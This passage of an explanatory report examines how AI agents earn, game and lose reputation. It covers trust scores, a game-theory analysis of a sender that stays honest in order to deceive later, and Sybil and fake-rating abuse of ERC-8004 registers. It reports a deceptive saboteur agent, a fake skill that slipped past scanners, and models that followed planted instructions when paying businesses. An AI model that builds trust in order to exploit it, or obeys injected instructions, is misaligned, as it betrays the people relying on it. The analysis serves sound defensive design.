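The first lie lowers the score to 0.83. Six lies bring it to 0.53 and the seventh to 0.48, so with forgetting, the receiver stops trusting the sender after seven lies instead of 20. But forgetting also reduces the weight of past lies, to less than a tenth of the original after 22 honest rounds. If a receiver believes anyone with a score of at least 0.75, the sender can lie in every seventh report indefinitely and still be believed.

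Sarker and colleagues recalculated the scores with different rates of forgetting. Multiplying old evidence by 0.9 after each game identified the saboteur most often, in 91.0% of assessments, compared with 89.8% without forgetting and 86.5% when old evidence lost half its weight. But their saboteur had the same aim throughout. Forgetting should help more against a partner that starts out honest and later becomes dishonest, a case they leave for future work.

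Even if a trust score responds faster to new reports, the sender can still choose which report to falsify. Suppose a sender gives 20 true reports that are each worth 1 to the receiver, then a false one that reduces the receiver's total by 100. A score that weights all reports equally would still be 0.91, although the receiver has lost 80 overall. Drongos also give false alarms when there is a large piece of food to steal.

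A receiver could instead weight reports by their stakes. If a report worth 100 counts as one report, the 20 small ones together count as 0.2. The sender's score before the lie is then 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55, barely above a newcomer's. Sarker and colleagues' program gives every game with evidence the same weight, which did little harm in their experiment because all the games used the same 100-point scale. In a system that handles both trivial and vital requests, equal weighting would let a sender earn trust on the trivial ones.

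Weighting reports by their stakes works poorly when errors are honest. A source that gets one in ten low-stakes reports wrong may get high-stakes reports wrong equally often, so its low-stakes reports are good evidence of its ability, and weighting by stakes would discard most of that evidence. It might make sense to keep one score for competence, which counts every report equally, and another for good faith, which gives more weight to reports where the sender could have gained by lying.

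### Why an enemy tells the truth for a time

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed how a dishonest sender builds a reputation and when the sender exploits it. In his models, a receiver can learn about the sender's motives only from what the sender does. *Honestly Dishonest* describes the two types of sender as a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, and an enemy, who wants the opposite. They deal with the receiver a fixed number of times, and even an enemy may tell the truth for a while to pass for a friend.

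A two-round example shows when this is worthwhile. In each round, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and only the sender knows which. The receiver states its probability that the claim is true, then learns the answer and loses the square of its error multiplied by the stakes. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) uses the same measure of loss. A friendly sender always tells the truth, while a hostile one gains whatever the receiver loses.

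In the second round the enemy has no reputation left to protect, so it lies if the receiver trusts it. If it lies in the first round, the receiver learns that it is an enemy and ignores its next report. The receiver then states a probability of 0.5 and loses 0.25 times the stakes.

Suppose the receiver is 90% sure that the sender is a friend and expects an enemy to lie in the first round. The receiver then assigns a 90% probability to whatever the sender reports. In that round, an enemy gains 0.81 by lying and 0.01 by telling the truth, a difference of 0.80. Telling the truth would convince the receiver that the sender is a friend, so a lie in the second round would gain the enemy 1 instead of 0.25. If the stakes are equal in both rounds, the enemy lies immediately, because the 0.75 it would gain by waiting is less than the 0.80 it would give up.

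Now suppose the receiver expects both friends and enemies to tell the truth in the first round. An enemy that lies in that round gains 1 immediately, but it is exposed and gets only 0.25 in the second round, instead of the 0.81 it could have gained by lying then. The difference is 0.56 times the second round's stakes, so the enemy tells the truth in the first round if the second round's stakes are at least 1.8 times the first's.

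| Receiver's initial belief that the sender is a friend | Second-round stakes, compared with the first | How often an enemy tells the truth first | Belief after a true report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 32% | 76% |
| 50% | 10 times as high | 75% | 57% |
| 90% | Equal | Never | 100% |
| 90% | 10 times as high | Always | 90% |

When the receiver starts at 50%, the enemy has to be unpredictable. If the receiver were sure the enemy would lie, it would ignore the report, and the enemy could improve its reputation by telling the truth without giving anything up. The enemy would gain more by lying if the receiver expected the truth.

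With equal stakes, the enemy tells the truth only while the receiver is still doubtful, because a sender that is already trusted gains little from another true report. Higher stakes in the second round make the enemy more honest in the first, but they also make a true report less informative. A true report raises the receiver's belief from 50% to 76% when the stakes are equal, but only to 57% when the second round matters ten times as much. Jøsang and Ismail's score rises by the same amount in both cases.

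In models of this kind, according to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), a player usually builds trust early and later destroys it by exploiting it. In their own model, a spy hides that she has secret information by not acting on it. Her target becomes less careful, and once the information is valuable enough, she uses it and gives herself away. An agent can therefore keep a clean record by waiting for a valuable chance to exploit trust, as well as by reporting honestly.

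A lie is less certain to expose an enemy when honest senders also make mistakes. Morris notes that Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque studied a version of Sobel's model in which the sender's information is imperfect. In that version, a false report does not prove that the sender is an enemy, so an enemy may be able to lie several times and pass the lies off as errors.

Morris shows that a concern for reputation can also make a good adviser lie. He describes a social scientist who is not racist but thinks affirmative action is the wrong policy. She may recommend it anyway, because opposing it could lead policy makers to suspect her of racism and discount her later advice. If she cares enough about the future, her advice carries no information. The negotiating agents could face a similar problem. Gemini often gave honest hard bargainers lower rubric scores, so an honest agent trying to raise its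 score would have a reason to accept bad deals.

### When future dealings keep a sender honest

In Sobel's model, an enemy gains nothing from telling the truth except the chance to deceive later. Many senders have other reasons to be truthful. An agent that sells information, for example, earns money for as long as its customers believe it.

Suppose a sender earns g from each honest report and G from a lie, after which nobody deals with it again. After each report, there is a probability d that the relationship continues. Honesty is then worth g + dg + d²g and so on, or g / (1 − d) in total, so the sender does better to stay honest if

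g / (1 − d) ≥ G

If a lie earns ten times as much as an honest report, d has to be at least 0.9, which means the sender must expect to make at least ten honest reports, counting the present one. A sender that knows which report is its last has no such reason to be honest then, and it will lie earlier if the gain is large enough. A receiver that relies on reputation therefore has to keep the gain from any single lie below what the sender expects to earn from the rest of the relationship.

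*Marginal Reputation* (2024) summarises a more general result from economics about a patient sender that reports to a series of receivers, each of whom deals with it only briefly. The sender can do at least as well as if it had publicly committed to the reporting rule that suits it best, provided that receivers can see its past reports and what was actually true, and think it might be the kind of sender that always follows that rule. *Marginal Reputation* itself examines the case where receivers see the reports but not the facts, which is common for AI agents that cannot check one another's answers.

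The sender's best rule may include some false alarms. Suppose danger is present 20% of the time, the receiver acts if the probability of danger is at least 50%, and the sender always wants it to act. The sender can report every danger and also raise a false alarm on 25% of safe occasions. Exactly half of its alarms are then true, so the receiver acts on all of them, twice as often as it would with an honest sender. Reputation keeps the false-alarm rate from rising above 25%, but it gives the sender no reason to lower it further.

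The negotiation study cannot show whether reputation makes language-model agents more honest, because its saboteur gained nothing from any deal and so had no future gains to lose by lying. RepuNet, a system that Sarker and colleagues mention, is more relevant. Its agents track one another's reputations in social dilemmas, where each can gain by exploiting the others but all do better if they cooperate. A direct test would reward the sender for each report its partners believe, give it one chance to gain by lying, and vary how many rounds remain afterward.

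Designers can also change the stakes over time. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analyse a relationship in which the receiver may have a hidden bias and the sender stops giving it information once the bias shows. If the possible bias is large, the best arrangement for both is to start with small decisions and move to larger ones, which gives a biased receiver a reason to behave well early on. With a bias of b, the stakes grow by a factor of 4b² per round. When b is 1, each decision matters four times as much as the one before, and the last of ten accounts for three-quarters of the total stakes.

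Starting with small decisions delays the harm but doesn't remove it. In one of Atakan and colleagues' examples, the receiver is initially 90% likely to be biased. If it has always behaved well, it is still 50% likely to be biased when it reaches the final and largest decision.

A deposit can deter lying even in the last round. In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a system in which agents sign their records and a program can confiscate an agent's deposit after misconduct. If a sender expects to earn 5 by being honest and 10 by lying, losing a deposit of 5 removes the gain from lying. The penalty works only if someone can establish that the report was false. A signature shows which agent submitted a record but, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, cannot guarantee that the record is true.

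## Registers that give AI agents lasting identities

The saboteur in the negotiation study faced the same partners for 20 games under the same name. Animals are in a similar position, since a marmot can't easily change its voice and hears the same few callers year after year. But an operator can copy an AI agent, rename it or move it to another model in seconds, and the agent may deal with thousands of strangers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that dishonest operators can avoid reputation systems by running swarms of cloned agents, because nobody has a sure way to tell apart agents with the same structure.

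Several projects aim to give AI agents lasting identities, often through a register where others can look up each agent's identifier.

### What ERC-8004 checks

ERC-8004 is a standard for such registers on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public database that many computers keep jointly and from which nobody can delete entries. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it so that agents from different organisations could find and assess one another even if they had never dealt with each other before. It went live in January 2026.

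The standard has three registers. The identity register gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The number is a token that the owner can sell or give away. The reputation register stores ratings from clients. The validation register is for checks by third parties, who might rerun an agent's work or examine a cryptographic proof of how it ran.

The identity register in Ethereum's *ERC-8004* checks very little. In the first draft, users had to check for themselves that the web domain in an entry belonged to the agent. The later version guarantees that a file belongs to the registered agent, but not that the advertised services work or are harmless.

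The rule on who may rate an agent has changed. In that wording, an agent had to sign a permission before a client could rate it. In the version now running, anyone except the agent's owner and operators can rate it, without showing that they have ever dealt with it, according to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

Requiring an agent's permission to review it keeps strangers from attacking its record, but a dishonest agent could refuse permission to clients it plans to cheat. Dropping the requirement lets any cheated client complain, but also lets in complaints from competitors that never hired the agent. Neither rule stops an owner from praising its own agent through a second blockchain account.

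Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an early rating that gives an agent 80 points with the comment "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." The comment mentions no task, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewer used the agent.

### Who writes the ratings

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum and two related networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. The validation register was not yet in use on these networks.

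| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for posting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

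A new wallet needs a little currency to pay the network's fees, so the researchers looked for Sybil identities by flagging groups of reviewers whose first funds came from a common source. Some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine, because the common source may be an exchange that funds the wallets of many unrelated customers.

Other evidence also suggests that few ratings describe real dealings. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each network included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* also finds that agents rarely rate one another, so they are not yet using the register to keep records of their peers.

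Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. A receiver therefore cannot correct for fake ratings by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

The register has since grown, but most rated agents still have few reviewers. Around the end of November 2026, the analytics site ASPERN counted 2.36 million registrations across Ethereum-compatible networks. Ten wallets had written 34% of the 911,582 ratings in its data, and 92% of rated agents had only one reviewer.

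### Why a better average does not help

ERC-8004 accepts almost any number as a rating, and its built-in summary is a plain average. Xiong and colleagues give the single rating that moves an average of n ratings from m to a target t:

(n + 1) × t − n × m

Suppose an agent has ten honest ratings of 70. One rating of 290 lifts its average to 90. If the register capped ratings at 100, the owner would need

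n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

top ratings, or 20 in this example. On Base they would cost about 5 cents in all. Most agents have so few ratings that the typical one needs only a single top rating to reach 90.

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with the median or with an average that leaves out extreme ratings. The median would defeat the lone rating of 290. But 11 fake ratings of 100, which would cost about 3 cents, would outnumber the ten honest ones and raise the median to 100. A plain average of capped ratings would resist this attack better. A register has to limit the influence of each person behind the wallets, as the researchers also recommend, because any rule that counts wallets gives the most influence to whoever opens the most.

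Fraudsters may have little to steal so far. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents. That is a small sum, even though it is 259 times the cost of a fake rating. The study did not test whether the fake ratings caused any losses.

### Sybil identities without a central authority

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Sybil attack on a register, in which an agent uses many extra identities to endorse itself. Another agent that looks it up before a deal finds these endorsements and misses a true warning among them.

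John Douceur of Microsoft Research named the attack in 2002 and argued that a system without a central authority cannot prevent it under realistic conditions. A receiver can find out whether two unknown names belong to different parties only by giving each a task that uses up some resource, such as computing power, or by asking identities it already accepts to vouch for them.

Giving each name a computing task shows that the names belong to separate participants only if everyone has similar resources and does the task at the same time. If the weakest honest participant has one processor, the receiver has to set a task that one processor can finish, so an operator with 1,000 processors can pass as 1,000 participants. If the receiver tests the names one after another, a single processor can pass for any number of them. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones fails once an attacker has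 enough accepted identities to vouch for the next ones.

Some systems for people avoid the problem by tying each account to a body, for example through an eye scan. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that this does not work for agents, which have no body and which an operator can duplicate for almost nothing. It suggests using a fingerprint of the model, a statement from the operator or a deposit instead. A model fingerprint cannot show how many independent parties there are, because thousands of unrelated operators may use the same model.

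### Whitewashing and the treatment of newcomers

Whitewashing, in which a cheat escapes its record by changing its name, requires only one identity at a time. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed it in 2001 using a game in which strangers meet repeatedly, each can gain by cheating the other, and anyone can freely return under a new name. Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues", because a cheat that changes its name is then treated as a newcomer again. Friedman and Resnick showed that no other arrangement does substantially better, so as long as players can change names freely, honest newcomers must suffer for what others might have done under an earlier name.

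How long newcomers must wait depends on how much an established agent can steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that handles its clients' money and attracts more of it as its reputation grows. Let v be the money it handles in one period, f the share it earns as a fee and t the share it could steal. A thief loses a deposit, which is a share k of v, and pays R to start again. Leaving out the agent's running costs, the immediate gain from stealing instead of working honestly is

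(t − f − k) × v − R

An agent considering theft must weigh the gain against the business it would lose while rebuilding its reputation. Suppose it handles $1,000 a month, earns 5% and could steal everything. In the month of the theft, it takes $1,000 instead of earning $50. If it then gets no business for n months as a newcomer before returning to full trade, an honest agent would earn $50 × (n + 1) over the same period, including the month of the theft. Honesty pays at least as well only if n is 19 or more.

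The table compares this with an entry fee and with a deposit of half the money handled, assuming that tying up the deposit costs the agent 1% of it per month.

| Protection | Waiting time if the agent handles $1,000 a month | If it handles $100,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 months | 19 months |
| Entry fee of $500 | 9 months | 19 months |
| Deposit of half the money handled | 11 months | 11 months |

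A fixed entry fee deters small thefts but has little effect on large ones. The deposit works equally well against both because it grows with the money at risk. Without any waiting time, the deposit would have to be about 96% of the money handled to remove the gain from theft, and tying up that much would cost honest agents almost a fifth of their earnings.

In Gatta and colleagues' full model, business returns gradually and depends on both an agent's average rating and the length of its record. A thief may then do better to keep its old name, because clients who value a long record highly may give more business to an old identity with some bad ratings than to a new one with none.

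### What the remedies cost in privacy and openness

An entry fee preserves privacy but keeps out honest people with little money. In the example, the $500 fee equals ten months' income for the smaller agent. The fee also does not stop anyone who expects to steal more than $500.

Deposits also favour the rich, and somebody has to decide when to confiscate them. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one contributor proposed that agents stake a sum that rises with the value of the tasks they may accept. If a bad rating alone were enough to confiscate the deposit, a competitor could take an honest agent's deposit away by setting up a few wallets and posting bad ratings from them.

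*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* instead recommends tying every agent to a verified person or organisation. The register can then show that a hundred endorsements come from one party, so that they can be disregarded. This deals with whitewashing too, because a new agent inherits its owner's record. But it lets others connect everything a person's agents do. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping from their employer. An airline could learn far more from that request than from a visit to its website.

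Friedman and Resnick proposed a compromise in which a trusted issuer gives each person only one identifier per market. The issuer can sign the identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, so it knows who has an identifier but not which one. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes something similar for ERC-8004. An agent could prove that its score is above a threshold without revealing which agent it is, and a built-in marker would stop it from using the same credential twice. This approach is still less open, because the issuer decides whom to admit. One person may also have good reasons to run many agents, so the single identifier would have to belong to the operator.

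Another approach is to limit how much fake identities can take instead of trying to prevent them. *AgentValve* (2026) caps the possible loss at the amount of trust that honest agents have extended to the fake identities. A group that honest agents have trusted with $60 can take at most $60, whether it has ten members or ten thousand. Nobody has to reveal a legal name, but a newcomer that no honest agent knows can do almost no business, which is another form of Friedman and Resnick's dues.

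A register can also stop owners from selling identities. In ERC-8004, the buyer of a well-rated identity acquires a record that somebody else earned. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes making the identity non-transferable and keeping penalties in force after an agent unlinks one of its registrations. But a ban on transfers would hamper services that register agents for others. Xiong and colleagues found one such service that had transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities. Owners could also get around the ban by selling the secret key that controls an identity, although the buyer could never be sure the seller had not kept a copy.

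### What a record belongs to

The vervet that listeners recognise by voice is also the animal that spots the predator and decides to call, so its past alarms are evidence of how reliable its next one will be. An AI agent's behaviour depends on its model and model version, its instructions and tools, and the operator who chose them. Any of these can change while the agent's name stays the same. For example, ERC-8004 lets an owner replace the file that describes an agent while keeping the agent's ID number and ratings.

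If the record belongs to the model, a mistake by one agent counts against every agent that uses the same model. That makes sense if the model caused the mistake, but not if one operator's instructions did. A record for each running copy avoids this problem, but some copies last only minutes. Flanagan describes agents that create subagents for part of a task, so a service has to work out what it needs to know about a program that has only just been created. The operator usually lasts longest and is the only one that can pay damages, but it may run good and bad agents at the same time.

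Two proposals combine several ways of identifying an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes fingerprints of an agent's algorithm and behaviour, a cryptographic identity, and rules on liability. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) calls for a link between the responsible user, the agent's code and whoever is accountable for it. A fingerprint could show that an agent has changed, but not whether the change made it more reliable.

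The receiver must then decide how much of the old record still counts. Suppose an agent with 200 correct reports and two false ones switches to a model that is right only half the time. After ten more reports, five of them false, Jøsang and Ismail's formula gives three different scores, depending on how the register treats the update.

| Treatment of the old record | Score after ten reports from the new model |
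|---|---|
| Keep it in full | 0.96 |
| Cut its weight to a twentieth | 0.72 |
| Delete it | 0.50 |

Keeping the full record hides the decline, but deleting it would let an operator clear a bad agent's record by releasing a trivial update. The compromise of reducing the weight of all earlier reports after each update can also be abused. An agent with two correct reports and 200 false ones scores 0.09 after one update, but an immediate second update raises its score to 0.40. A register could prevent this by reducing the weight of only the good reports, but honest operators would then have a reason to delay improvements, since every update would lower their scores.

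### Hijacked agents and invented credentials

An agent can also change without its operator's knowledge. An attacker may steal the key that signs the agent's messages, or slip instructions into something the agent reads. A stolen key is the easier problem to fix. Singh (2026) notes that the key that owns an ERC-8004 identity can differ from the key the agent works with, so an owner who keeps the first key safe can replace the second if it is stolen.

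Planted instructions don't change an agent's keys, so the agent still signs its messages correctly. Attackers can plant them through skills, which are packages of instructions that agents load to learn a new task. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the security firm AIR built a harmless fake skill and got it past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. With a harmful skill, an attacker could have used the good records of many agents at once, and receivers would have seen no warning in the agents' scores.

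It is hard to say what should happen to an agent's record after a hijacking. The false reports are a poor guide to how the agent will behave once its operator has removed the skill, so a receiver trying to predict that behavior should mostly disregard them. But if operators could clear a record by reporting a hijacking, dishonest operators would report hijackings that never happened. One solution is to let the agent recover its accuracy score but keep a mark against the operator for poor security, which helps predict whether the agent will be hijacked again.

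A sender may also invent a good record instead of earning or stealing one. In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested this in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where customers' agents choose between businesses' agents. Some businesses made up awards or customer reviews, and others planted instructions for the customer's agent in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these tricks. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to businesses with invented awards or reviews, and sent all their payments to businesses that planted instructions.

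A register could help agents verify a claimed award if the awarding body signed a statement confirming it. An agent could then check the signature instead of judging how convincing the text is. ERC-8004's description files don't provide this protection by themselves, because the agents' owners write them.

### Identity, intent and accountability

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that a website can learn from an agent's identity which agent is visiting, but not whether to give it access. The fake skill supports her point, because every affected agent would have passed an identity check. A new agent that gives its real name but plans to cheat on its first job would also pass.

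The usual reply is that nobody can hold an agent's operator to account without knowing who the operator is. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a purchasing agent that runs under an existing company account with broad permissions. It orders goods outside company policy and changes suppliers' bank details. The company can see which account did this, but no named person is responsible for the agent, and its logs are too scattered to show clearly what happened. Bradshaw wants each agent to have a named sponsor, limited powers and records reliable enough to use in an investigation.

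Both arguments are sound, but they apply at different times. Knowing an agent's identity matters most after it has done harm, when someone has to pay for the damage or lose their reputation. It prevents harm only indirectly, if the operator expects to be found and has something to lose. If the first deal with an agent could be disastrous, the receiver needs limits on what the agent can do, whoever runs it.

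Standards bodies are working on identity and permission together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) as part of a series on agents' identity, authentication (confirming that an agent is the one it claims to be) and authorization (establishing what it may do). ERC-8004 adds public ratings because it is meant for strangers, whereas a company that runs its own agents can set their permissions directly. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified way to establish AI agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

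Some companies want to base agents' identities on existing internet systems. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, says the internet already provides the blueprint. He is an executive at GoDaddy, which stands to gain because it sells domain names and contributed to a naming service for agents. Domain names make it harder to impersonate an established agent, but a cheat can buy another name.

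The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, discussed agents in several sessions at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco. According to Flanagan, one joint session examined OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. OAuth identifiers have often not clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. Another session covered how to trace actions that one agent delegates to another.

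Flanagan also points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. A hotel, for example, needs to know that an agent may spend $300 on a room, but not whose agent it is or what else that person's agents have been doing. An issuer could hold the person's name and release it only after a dispute. The hotel could then hold someone responsible, but it could not build up a record of the agent across bookings unless the agent chose to reuse the same identifier.
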